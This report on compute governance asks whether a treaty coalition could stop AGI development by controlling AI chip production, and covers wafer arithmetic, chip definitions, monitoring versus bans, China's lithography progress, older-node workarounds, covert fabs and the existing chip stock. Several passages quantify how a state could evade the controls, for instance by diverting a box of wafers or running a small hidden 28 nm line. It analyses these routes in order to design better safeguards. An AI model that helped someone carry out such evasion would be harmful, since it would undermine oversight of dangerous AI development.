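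A blocker should not rely on this too heavily. A fab owner who expected the order could cut the machines off from outside networks, leaving the blocker to wait for parts to wear out. Nobody has tried this on an EUV fab. The nearest test came in October 2022, when American export rules led equipment suppliers to withdraw their staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese memory maker. This disrupted the company's plans, but it kept making memory chips. It used DUV machines, which more than one company makes, and could replace some of what it had lost through other suppliers. An EUV fab would have a harder time, but we can only guess how much harder.

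### How many wafers make a million chips?

A blocker that lets the fabs run has to know how large a leak of chips would matter. A million H100s is a convenient example because it is ten times the 100,000 chips that a leading training run used in 2025.

The first step is to work out the size of the processor, or die. Dean gives the H100 a total processing performance of 15,800, which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Its performance density, which is that total per square millimetre of silicon, is given as 19.4. Dividing the total by the density gives a die of 814 square millimetres, about the size of a large postage stamp.

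Wafers are 300 mm across, and Epoch AI assumes that the outer 3 mm is unusable, which leaves a diameter d of 294 mm. A standard approximation for the number N of whole dies of area A on a wafer is:

N = πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the area of a die, which gives 83. The second subtracts about 23 incomplete dies around the edge, which leaves 60.

Not all of those dies work. Epoch AI puts the usual yield at advanced nodes between 50% and 85%, with lower yields for large dies, and the packaging yield for chips like the H100 between 95% and 99%. At yields of 70% and 97%, one wafer gives about 41 finished chips, so a million chips need about 25,000 wafers. The highest yields in those ranges would lower that to about 20,000 wafers, and the lowest would raise it to about 35,000. At 41 chips per wafer and Epoch AI's median price of $17,500 a wafer, the processed silicon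 for each chip costs about $430. The chip sold for around $30,000.

The same million chips also need packaging and memory. An H100 package has room for six HBM stacks of about 11 by 11 mm, so it takes up at least 1,540 square millimetres of a packaging wafer, and about 27 packages fit on each wafer. Each chip carries 80 gigabytes of HBM. At $12 to $15 a gigabyte, a price Epoch AI used for an older generation, the memory for all million chips costs around $1 billion.

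| Input | Needed for one million H100s | World supply in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers (3 nm and 5 nm) | 25,000 | 3.2 to 3.8 million | under 1% |
| Packaging wafers | 38,000 | about 640,000 | about 6% |
| HBM | 80 million gigabytes | $35 billion | about 3% |

The logic wafers equal about four days of TSMC's 5 nm output in 2025. A single very large fab that makes 100,000 wafers a month could produce them in a week, or 2% of a year. One EUV machine could print all their EUV layers in about two months, assuming around fourteen such layers per wafer and the 230 wafers an hour that ASML quotes for its current model. A real machine would take longer.

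Diverting a few wafers could therefore supply many chips. If someone diverted one wafer in 500 from that fab for a year, the missing 2,400 wafers could become nearly 100,000 H100s, as many as in the hypothetical Grok 4 cluster. Fabs move wafers in sealed boxes of 25, and one box could yield a thousand H100s, enough to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 within months. A single wafer holds more than twice the sixteen chips that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

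Processors are useless without memory and packaging, so a blocker with inspectors at all three steps has three chances to notice a diversion. Diverting enough for a million chips would take 6% of the packaging capacity, which is easier to notice on a production line running near its limit than in a warehouse of finished goods. But a diversion of a few thousand chips would be too small to notice at any step. Defective parts make diversion harder to detect, because a fab discards many dies in normal operation and someone has to check that they really are defective. For finished chips, the MIRI draft counts broken ones as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

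Newer designs get more computing power from each wafer. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. At that rate, Google's chips alone add the equivalent of a million H100s every six or seven weeks.

### Can phone chips continue?

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* claims that a blocker could stop production of AI chips while letting the same factories keep making phone chips. The objection is that both are made on the same production lines. The H100, an AI chip, uses a variant of TSMC's 5 nm process, and the same blank wafers and EUV machines can be used to make either kind of chip.

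Inside the fab, though, the difference is obvious. A fab needs a separate set of masks for each product, so its managers know what they are printing. A wafer of H100s carries about 60 very large dies, while a wafer of phone processors, at around 100 square millimetres each, carries about 600. Scher and colleagues conclude that the chips are easy to tell apart, and list two more signs, a large amount of HBM and parts specialised for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers).

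The same draft acknowledges that there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips. For installed chips, it avoids the problem by counting a cluster's total computing capacity, whatever kind of chips it contains. Inspectors at a factory can't do this, because the chips leaving it are not yet part of any cluster. Article VI, which covers production, therefore needs a definition of an AI chip, but leaves it to an annex that nobody has written.

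Each obvious definition of an AI chip excludes some chips that matter or includes some that don't. Dean counts a chip as relevant to AI if its total processing performance is at least 4,000 and its performance density is at least 4. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card would count, since its total processing performance is about 5,300 when its matrix units are included. Nvidia's H20, designed for sale in China under American export limits, scores about 2,400 and would not count, although it has more fast memory than an H100 and is good at running finished models. Die size fails as a test because designers can split a processor into several small dies and join them during packaging. The presence of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the best single test, since it includes the H20 and excludes the RTX 4090, but some AI chips don't use HBM. For example, Cerebras, an American company, makes a processor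 out of a whole wafer and puts the working memory on the silicon itself.

The claim holds well for phones and ordinary laptops, whose processors are small and use no HBM. It is weaker for gaming cards and workstation chips. A definition strict enough to stop a rival from collecting high-end graphics cards would also take them away from gamers. A blocker could combine several tests and treat anything that passes only some of them as suspect. This would slow down some legitimate products, which seems acceptable if the alternative is shutting the fabs altogether.

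The tests also work only if the fab's managers are honest or inspectors can watch them. A customer who hid an AI chip design in an order for phone chips would have to fool engineers who can see the masks. But a government that controlled the fab could order the engineers to print AI chips, and annual inspections would come too late to stop it.

### Monitoring production or halting it

Scher and colleagues prefer to let production continue under supervision. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the fabrication of the logic die and the HBM, through packaging, testing and sale, until it reached a declared data centre. Where tracking was impossible, production would stop until it became possible. Member countries could normally sell chips to each other, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which would start with the United States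 and China. Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly because a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can make chips for many. The council could also cap yearly production, so that no country could build up a large stock and then leave the agreement.

Their fallback is to ban all new AI chips if monitoring and anti-smuggling measures prove impractical. They prefer not to start with a ban because the world would lose the benefits of chips that run existing AI systems. A ban would also need inspectors to check that the factories were making only other products.

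The case for monitoring chipmaking rests on arms-control precedents. For thirteen years after the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile plants and weigh, or sometimes X-ray, vehicles leaving them. Chips are harder to monitor because one person can carry a box of wafers, while a missile needs a large truck. Scher and colleagues also admit that a chip's function is hard to judge from the outside. Another difficulty is that most AI chips come from Taiwan, whose legal status is disputed. Scher and colleagues argue that Taiwan could accept chip inspections as it already accepts international nuclear inspections, which take place under an agreement with the United States and the inspecting agency even though Taiwan does not belong to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

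Recent chip controls have not stopped large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. American export rules restrict sales but do not follow every chip from the fab to the data centre, so the draft's system ought to leak less, but it would have to leak very little. Dean forecast that companies would produce 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If inspectors lost track of 1% of those, a rival could collect 250,000.

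A ban on new AI chips would make inspection simpler than monitoring would, because any new chip would be evidence of a violation. Under monitoring, inspectors have to match millions of legal chips to millions of records, and a thousand missing chips look like a clerical error. With a ban, the HBM and CoWoS lines could close almost entirely, because they have few other customers. A ban would also keep a rival from legally buying a large number of chips for a declared data centre and then seizing them.

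A ban's weakness is that logic fabs stay open to make phone chips, and they keep the people and machines that can make AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that a processor die leaves the fab about ten weeks before the finished chip ships, though its earlier estimate was sixteen weeks. A government that seized a working fab could have new AI chips within months if it also had HBM and a packaging line. If the ban had dismantled the HBM and packaging lines, rebuilding them would take longer than making the processors. Under monitoring, those lines would stay in use, so a country that broke away would already have everything it needed to make AI chips.

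Scher and colleagues accept that getting rid of chips would lengthen the breakout time, the time between a rival's decision to build an AGI and its success. But they don't think this gain clearly outweighs the drawbacks as long as tracking works. The choice between monitoring and a ban depends on how small a cluster is dangerous. If a rival needs 100,000 chips, monitoring can still work if a few boxes of wafers go missing. If it needs a thousand, one box is enough, and a ban that also dismantles the HBM and packaging lines is much safer.

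## How could a rival make chips after those steps were closed?

A rival that lost access to ASML's machines and TSMC's fabs could try to build its own lithography machines, keep older ones running, or make weaker chips and use more of them. China has been doing all three since the United States and its allies began restricting its chip industry, so its experience is the closest thing to a real test of a supply cut. The test is imperfect because the restrictions have gaps that a determined blocker would close, but few other rivals could put as many engineers or as much money into getting around the restrictions.

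### What China can still buy

The United States began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China. ASML says it has never sold one to a customer there, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The rules for the older DUV machines are looser. The most important of these are the immersion models, which pass the light through a layer of very pure water to print finer patterns. A fab can use them to make 7 nm chips by printing each layer in several passes, a technique called multipatterning.

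The Netherlands restricts many immersion lithography machines but still lets ASML sell one, the NXT:1980i, to certain Chinese companies for making older chips such as 28 nm. That machine can also make 7 nm chips. Ball (2025) told the US House of Representatives that Chinese companies either stockpile these machines or move them to more advanced production lines. The House Select Committee on the CCP found in *Selling the Forges of the Future* that some bans apply only to particular companies, so other Chinese buyers can still order the same equipment.

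In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an October 2026 interview, the researcher Nick Brown estimates that China imported about 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025. That was close to two-thirds of ASML's exports of these machines.

The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would close much of this gap. It would ban sales of immersion machines to five Chinese chipmakers and, according to Tom's Hardware, servicing of the machines they already have. The Netherlands and Japan would get 150 days to adopt matching rules. At the end of November 2026 the bill had not become law, and the Dutch government was resisting it, as EconoTimes reported in *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access*. So China has not yet had to run its advanced fabs without any of the outside service they depend on.

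The latest American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres need a licence to rent significant computing power on advanced chips to Chinese companies. The rule also leaves fabs fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is not an AI chip. It tightens control of what foreign fabs make for China but doesn't cover the machines that China already owns.

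### What Chinese fabs have made

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and relies on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the country's biggest chip manufacturer, to make them. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis counted 507,000 Ascend chips shipped in 2024 and forecast 805,000 for 2025. A 2026 Epoch AI study of Huawei forecasts 1.5 million for 2026. Those would amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with around 23 million for Nvidia's output that year.

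The controls slowed China's chip production but left it far above zero. A ratio of about 25 to 1 looks like success for a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but not for a blocker, because 880,000 H100-equivalents would fill almost nine clusters of the size that could train Grok 4 in two months.

Much of this production has not been Chinese, however. Engineers who took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and its estimate for the year depends on where the memory comes from:

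| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably Chinese, slower than HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are the best guide to what a rival could do alone. Each does about half the arithmetic of an H100, so together they do about as much as 120,000 H100s, slightly more than the 100,000 chips of a leading training run in 2025. But SMIC prints the processors on ASML's DUV machines, so the chips show what a country can do without new EUV machines or foreign memory. They are weak evidence of what it could do if it lost its DUV machines too.

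Memory is the tightest limit. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was making very little HBM at the start of 2026, and Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best. Huawei responded by designing the 950PR around ordinary memory, which gives it half the bandwidth of the older 910C. Huawei uses this chip for reading prompts, because that takes more arithmetic and less data transfer than writing answers. Closing the HBM lines would therefore make a rival's chips worse but wouldn't stop it from making them. If a legal definition of an AI chip depended on HBM, it probably wouldn't cover the 950PR.

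SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Large processors are especially hard to make because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In 2025, SemiAnalysis described SMIC's yields on its 7 nm-class processes as poor, which made small phone processors a better use of its capacity. Huawei's 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, but its later 950 has two of about 400, and Epoch AI thinks the likely reason for the change is yield. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them, and one of its high-speed systems has 384 chips, while Nvidia's comparable system has 72.

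China could make many more AI chips with the machines it has. Brown estimates that if it used all its lithography systems for AI chips and made no phone processors, it could produce roughly a tenth of American output through 2035. A tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output alone would be 2.3 million H100-equivalents a year. If China kept importing machines at the recent rate, he thinks it could approach parity with American output within a decade.

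### The Shenzhen EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's best machines are about the size of a school bus. It had generated EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The Chinese government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and the Chinese authorities did not respond to its questions.

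Former ASML engineers built the machine by reverse-engineering ASML's products. They salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, and about 100 recent graduates took components apart and reassembled them. The optics are the weakest part, because the researchers struggled to get mirrors comparable to those Zeiss makes for ASML, each of which takes months to produce.

ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and chips made with its machines reached the market in 2019. If China needed the same 18 years from its own prototype, it would get there in 2043. But ASML didn't know which approach would work. For example, it tried xenon as the light source before settling on tin, and China can skip that experiment.

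AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* makes a more careful comparison. Its preferred match for the Shenzhen machine is one of ASML's demonstration machines from 2006 or 2008, which came 14 and 12 years before TSMC used EUV to make 5 nm chips commercially in 2020. The same gap counted from 2025 would bring China to that stage between 2037 and 2039. Another method counts from the start of each effort. The American-led industry took 23 years from the start of commercial EUV development in 1997. If serious Chinese work began between 2015 and 2021 and took as long, China would reach the same stage between 2038 and 2044.

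These dates are for large-scale commercial production, which is much harder than making a few working chips. ASML had machines that could have been called "pre-commercial" for about thirteen years before commercial production began. China could therefore meet the 2030 target for working chips and still have no EUV industry until the late 2030s.

China has made modest progress since the Reuters report. A Chinese start-up, Landau Flint, exhibited a prototype EUV light source in Shanghai in 2026. The company advertises more than 15 watts for one of its models, while commercial machines need hundreds, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. Landau Flint's staff expect series production in three to five years. In the same month, a Huawei executive, Richard Yu, confirmed that China was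 developing an EUV machine but gave no date (iXBT, *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф*, 2026). Chinese media claimed in March 2025 that Huawei would mass-produce EUV machines in 2026, but Tom's Hardware notes that no primary source confirmed this. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) is similarly cautious about the latest claims.

### Using older chips and more electricity

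A rival that can't make modern chips can still make old ones. Suppose it wants 10,000 H100-equivalents, which at nominal speed could do 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. That is the size at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs outright. An H100 does 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so if another chip does p trillion, the rival needs this many of them:

n = 10,000 × 990 / p

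Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and the size of the cooling equipment to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents running on 170 megawatts. Its Ascend 910B and 910C chips are a fair guide to how much power 7 nm chips need, though many of the processors may have come from TSMC. Each H100-equivalent takes about 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network. At that rate, 10,000 would take 21 megawatts, compared with about 13 for real H100s. The rival would need about 20,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips to match 10,000 H100s.

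The closest well-documented match for a 14 nm chip is Nvidia's V100 from 2017. TSMC made it with an improved version of its 16 nm process, which is roughly comparable to SMIC's 14 nm process. A V100 does 125 trillion operations a second, so the rival needs about 79,000 of them. An eight-chip V100 server draws up to 3.5 kilowatts, so they would draw up to about 35 megawatts in total. The hardware is old, but OpenAI trained GPT-3 on it.

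Nobody has built a modern training chip at 28 nm, so the figures for the last case are guesses. Nvidia's M40, a 28 nm chip from 2015, is a poor guide because it has no special units for multiplying matrices. Matching 10,000 H100s would take about 1.4 million M40s. A V100 redrawn for 28 nm is a better guide. TSMC advertised its 16 nm process as twice as dense as its 28 nm process, with up to 70% less power at the same speed. A 28 nm chip as large as the V100 would therefore hold half the circuits, do about 62 trillion operations a second, and draw about 500 watts. Matching 10,000 H100s would take 160,000 of these chips and about 115 megawatts, if the servers and network add as much overhead as they do for the V100.

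| Process | Chip behind the estimate | Chips needed | Electricity | Logic wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm family | Nvidia H100 | 10,000 | 13 MW | 250 |
| 7 nm | Huawei Ascend 950; power from Horinger | 20,000 | 21 MW | 600 |
| 14 nm class | Nvidia V100 | 79,000 | 35 MW | 1,900 |
| 28 nm | V100 redrawn for 28 nm | 160,000 | 115 MW | 3,900 |

The wafer figures assume 41 working chips per wafer, as in the earlier H100 calculation, except for the Ascend 950, where they assume that half of the dies work. The 28 nm estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

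Real performance would also fall further behind with older generations of chips. A 28 nm cluster would have sixteen times as many chips as an H100 cluster, so it would lose more time moving data between them. Each chip also needs its own fast memory. If each had 16 gigabytes, the smaller of the two sizes Nvidia sold with the V100, 160,000 chips would need about 2.6 million gigabytes, three times as much as 10,000 H100s. A rival without HBM would have to use slower memory, which would leave the processors idle while data loaded.

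Even so, the rival would need only 3,900 wafers, which a fab that makes 40,000 a month could print in three days. The electricity would be inconvenient for a government but would not stop it, since 115 megawatts for a year is about one terawatt-hour, or roughly $80 million at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Older technology would make the rival's cluster larger, more expensive and easier to see, but the rival could still build it.

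### Is 28 nanometres the right line?

Scher and colleagues define an "advanced" chip as one made with a 28 nm or newer process. Their draft would let treaty members freely sell each other advanced chips that aren't AI chips, along with the machines to make them, but selling either to a country outside the treaty would need the coalition's permission. This covers far more than AI, because 28 nm chips go into cars, televisions and routers.

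The line doesn't seem too strict. A government with one ordinary 28 nm fab could make enough chips to match 10,000 H100s, so a line at 7 nm would leave a large gap. An even better reason for the line is that the NXT:1980i can print both 28 nm and 7 nm chips, so a blocker that lets a country equip a 28 nm fab also gives it the lithography for 7 nm. The record in China is what one would expect from a rule that tried to separate the two uses after the sale.

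The line may still be too loose, because performance doesn't drop suddenly below it. Moving back to 40 nm would roughly halve the density again, so the rival would need about 320,000 chips and perhaps 200 megawatts or more. That is a bad way to build a cluster, but better algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed. If the necessary computation fell threefold a year, the same job would take about 1,300 chips after five years.

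The draft also leaves a gap by defining AI chips as a subset of advanced chips. A matrix processor from a 40 nm fab wouldn't count as an AI chip, so inspectors following AI chips out of the factory could ignore it. The separate limit on clusters covers any kind of chip, so it might still apply to the finished machine. It would be simpler to define AI chips by what they can do and use the 28 nm threshold only for general trade.

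### Could a rival build a fab in secret?

China hid much of the Shenzhen project, but several people talked to Reuters, which published details of the prototype less than a year after it began running. Recruits worked under false names, and no one outside the compound was supposed to know what they were building or that they were there. Huawei kept its chip teams apart so that few employees knew the scope of the work. Thousands of engineers across the country took part in the wider effort. An intelligence agency would probably have heard about the prototype before Reuters did.

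The prototype was also a single machine that did not have to produce anything. Besides lithography machines, a working fab needs machines that deposit, etch, clean and measure, and a steady supply of chemicals, gases, water and spare parts. An EUV machine alone has more than 100,000 components. Scher and colleagues describe the supply chain for AI chips as hard to replicate secretly, which seems right for EUV.

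The answer is less certain for older chips. A rival that wanted 3,900 wafers in a year would need only 325 a month, a tiny output by industrial standards. If each wafer needed about fifteen passes through an immersion machine that handled 200 passes an hour, one machine could finish the year's wafers in under two weeks. A line this small would be much easier to conceal than a commercial fab, though it would still need at least one machine for every other step and staff who knew how to run them. Reuters found older ASML lithography equipment in Chinese auction listings as late as October 2025, so a blocker couldn't assume it knew where every old machine was.

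A country with a chip industry might not need a hidden fab, since it could order a known one to make a small batch of AI chips. Other countries would have to import the machines and the people, and both would attract attention. The danger of secret production therefore comes mostly from the few countries that already have several known fabs, and inspectors would matter most there.

Materials may be easier to control than machines. The AI Futures Project reports that Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the light-sensitive coatings for some of the older DUV processes that China already uses. A hidden fab would have to make its own coatings or draw on existing stock, which would soon spoil.

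### Would the delay last a decade?

Scher and colleagues say that if a coalition decommissioned the existing AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. The forecasts for EUV and the record so far support this. In December 2019 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University predicted in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within ten years. Seven years later China still hasn't built one, despite strong state backing.

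The wait could be shorter for immersion DUV machines. The AI Futures Project expects Chinese machines that can make 7 nm chips on a commercial scale around 2035, with a range of 2032 to 2038. It compares China's progress with ASML's in 2007, because China's best prototype in 2025 was for 28 nm chips. In March 2026, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expected fully Chinese DUV machines by 2030. Small-scale production has already begun, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). But the leading Chinese machine uses a kind of lens that Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. If a blocker could cut off such parts, the first wholly Chinese machine would be further away than reports of production suggest.

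Several things could speed up a second attempt at EUV lithography. Much of the research is public, former employees know much of what isn't, and governments can steal more. The latest round of China's national chip fund has about $48 billion, and lithography is one of its targets. AI systems may also help, for example by writing the millions of lines of code that an EUV machine needs. But ASML had TSMC, Intel and Samsung as partners to test its machines, and its suppliers already led the world. Chinese chipmakers have less experience and have preferred ASML's machines whenever they could get them.

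These forecasts are all about when a country could make chips at a commercial scale and a reasonable cost, but a rival who thought AGI was worth any price could accept very poor machines. If China perfected the rest of an EUV machine but had only a 15-watt light source, it might print five wafers an hour, compared with about 230 for ASML's current model, because printing speed depends largely on the power of the light. If only one die in ten worked, each wafer would yield six chips. Ten thousand H100-class chips would then take about 1,700 wafers, each with fourteen EUV layers, and the machine would finish in a little over six months. No company could make money this way, but a government could get its cluster years before it had a commercial chip industry.

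That calculation leaves out the optics, which are the hardest part, and the memory and packaging, which a blocker would also have closed off. Even so, it means the decade is a better estimate for rebuilding an industry than for making one dangerous batch of chips. A country that kept its DUV machines would need only memory, packaging and a supply of parts, not new lithography. A country that had lost every immersion machine and had to start from its own prototypes might need five to ten years to make a small batch at 7 nm. A country with no chip industry seems likely to need more than a decade.

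## Would the chips already installed or stockpiled be enough?

Closing every chokepoint in the supply chain would cut off new AI chips, but existing ones would keep working, and a rival that already owned enough of them wouldn't need a fab. Whether the existing chips would be enough depends on how many there are, who holds them and how long they last.

### How many AI chips exist

Epoch AI publishes the most complete public count of AI chips sold. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) put total sales at over 15 million H100-equivalents. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) later put the total at about 16 million for September 2025 and 20 million for the end of that year.

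The total for late 2026 has to be estimated from several sources. According to Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the computing capacity of all the chips ever sold grew 2.6x in the year to mid-2026. Epoch's figures imply about 12 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025, so the stock was about 31 million a year later. Dean forecasts that 25 million H100-equivalents will be made during 2026, which would bring the stock to about 45 million by the end of the year. Epoch's growth rate for new chips suggests about 50 million.

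That growth rate comes from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The computing power that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. The stock is growing at a similar pace, so most of it is new. About 19 million of the 31 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 were less than a year old. A halt in mid-2025 would have left the world with 12 million instead of the 31 million it had a year later.

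These numbers are estimates, because most chip companies don't publish their sales. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes the revenue from AI hardware, divides it among the chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides each share by an estimated price. For Google's chips, it works from the revenue of Broadcom, which has them made. The Nvidia estimates can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, called Blackwell, not counting China. Epoch had estimated 4.3 million and 2.5 million.

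Other estimates have been much further off. In early January 2026 Epoch estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon announced 1.4 million. Each chip does about two-thirds as much arithmetic as an H100, so the correction cut the estimate of the world's stock by over 700,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice what the largest data centre held in June 2025. A blocker that relied on public data could therefore miss a whole cluster.

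Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* lists the known gaps in its data. The data start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for most others, and they leave out smaller designers. Epoch reasons that growth has been so fast that the early years hardly matter, which is true of the total. A blocker might still care about those years, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s that predate the data. Epoch also doesn't subtract retired chips or count Nvidia's unsold inventory.

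The count covers delivered chips, many of which are not yet running. If installation takes three months, about 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 were still in transit, in storage or in unfinished data centres. If a sudden halt had come then, a fifth of the world's AI computing power would not yet have been installed.

### Who has them, and where

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned over 70% of the stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Everybody else, including specialist cloud companies, AI developers, universities and governments, owned less than a quarter, or up to 5 million H100-equivalents.

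Epoch AI has also used customs records to trace chips by country. It estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. China's share is about twice as large as in the ownership figures, and smuggling probably explains most of the difference. Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

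A coalition led by the United States and China would therefore have over 80% of the stock on its members' territory. The other 18%, spread over the rest of the world, would have been about 3.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts those chips as belonging to the cloud companies. This makes it easier to block a rival that rents its chips, because the owner can cut off access without anyone having to locate the chips. The owner can also start using them itself.

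Most of these chips do something other than train leading models. Epoch estimates the five best-equipped developers used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Many of the others are used to select advertisements and posts for social networks, or to run models that somebody else trained. But the hardware is the same, so an owner could turn an advertising cluster into a training cluster by changing its software. By outside estimates, Meta used about half of its chips for advertising and content systems and half for advanced AI in mid-2025. It then shifted towards AI.

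### What one per cent of the stock can do

One per cent of 15 million H100-equivalents is 150,000. At 10^15 useful FLOP/s each, the rate in the earlier examples, the time they need for a training run of 10^26 FLOP is:

10^26 / (150,000 × 10^15) ≈ 670,000 seconds ≈ 7.7 days

That run would be about five times the size of GPT-4's. A run the size of Grok 4's would take 39 days. The assumed rate allows for some waste, since it is about half of an H100's theoretical maximum with 8-bit numbers, which many developers now use for training. If the cluster ran at only a third of the assumed rate, the smaller run would still take just over three weeks.

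A rival doesn't have to be one of the largest companies to hold this much. The table compares some holdings at the end of 2025, when the stock was 20 million. The figures for OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, which made Grok 4) come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and include rented chips.

| Holding | H100-equivalents | Share of the stock | Time to repeat Grok 4's training |
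|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all uses | 5 million | 25% | 1.2 days |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 9% | 3.4 days |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | about 1 million | 5% | 5.8 days |
| Chips smuggled into China, median estimate | 660,000 | 3% | 8.8 days |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 3% | 9.4 days |
| One per cent | 200,000 | 1% | 29 days |

None of these holders could put every chip into one run, because the chips are spread across many buildings and most are busy. But some single sites have also passed one per cent. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis had 200,000 H100-equivalents by February 2025, and an Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic had 300,000 by June, according to Epoch AI.

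So halting chip production alone does not stop a rival that holds even a small share of the existing stock. The main counterargument is that AGI might need far more computation than any model so far. If it needs 10^29 FLOP, 200 times as much as Grok 4, a rival with 150,000 H100-equivalents would take 21 years, and a production halt would look like a strong measure. It would look weaker against a company with Google's 5 million, which could do the same run in under eight months if it could use them all. Better algorithms would also help the smaller rival. If they cut the computation needed threefold a year, the run would need only 10^26 FLOP after a little over six years, and that rival could then finish it in eight days.

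A halt would still help, because the stock of chips would otherwise grow two- or threefold every year, making every small share of it more dangerous.

### How quickly chips fail

If chips broke down fast enough, a blocker could halt production and wait. The best-known public measurement is in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and faults in the HBM caused another 72. If each of those 220 faults had permanently disabled a chip, the cluster would have lost 1.3% of its chips in 54 days, or about 9% a year. The true rate was probably lower, because some faults go away when an operator restarts the machine.

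In early 2025 Epoch AI estimated that failures had removed about 7% of all the Nvidia computing power ever installed, or up to 27% on pessimistic assumptions. These are totals, and they need converting into yearly rates. Suppose that the computing power sold grows at a continuous rate g and that chips fail at a constant rate λ. The share of it that has failed by any given moment is then:

λ / (g + λ)

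The stock of Nvidia chips was growing about 2.3x a year at the time, which makes g about 0.83. A loss of 7% then implies that about 6% of working chips fail each year, which fits Meta's figures. The pessimistic estimate, a loss of 27%, implies that slightly more than a quarter fail each year. That rate is so high because the average chip was little more than a year old and had not had long to fail.

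Rounded to 9% and 30%, these are plausible low and high rates, both slightly favorable to the blocker. The table applies them to the mid-2026 stock and to a rival with 150,000 H100-equivalents, assuming nobody makes more chips.

| | Today | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock, 9% fail each year | 31 million | 19 million | 12 million |
| World stock, 30% fail each year | 31 million | 5.2 million | 880,000 |
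| The rival's chips, 9% | 150,000 | 94,000 | 58,000 |
| The rival's chips, 30% | 150,000 | 25,000 | 4,200 |
| Time for the rival to do 10^26 FLOP, 9% | 8 days | 12 days | 20 days |
| Time for the rival to do 10^26 FLOP, 30% | 8 days | 46 days | 9 months |

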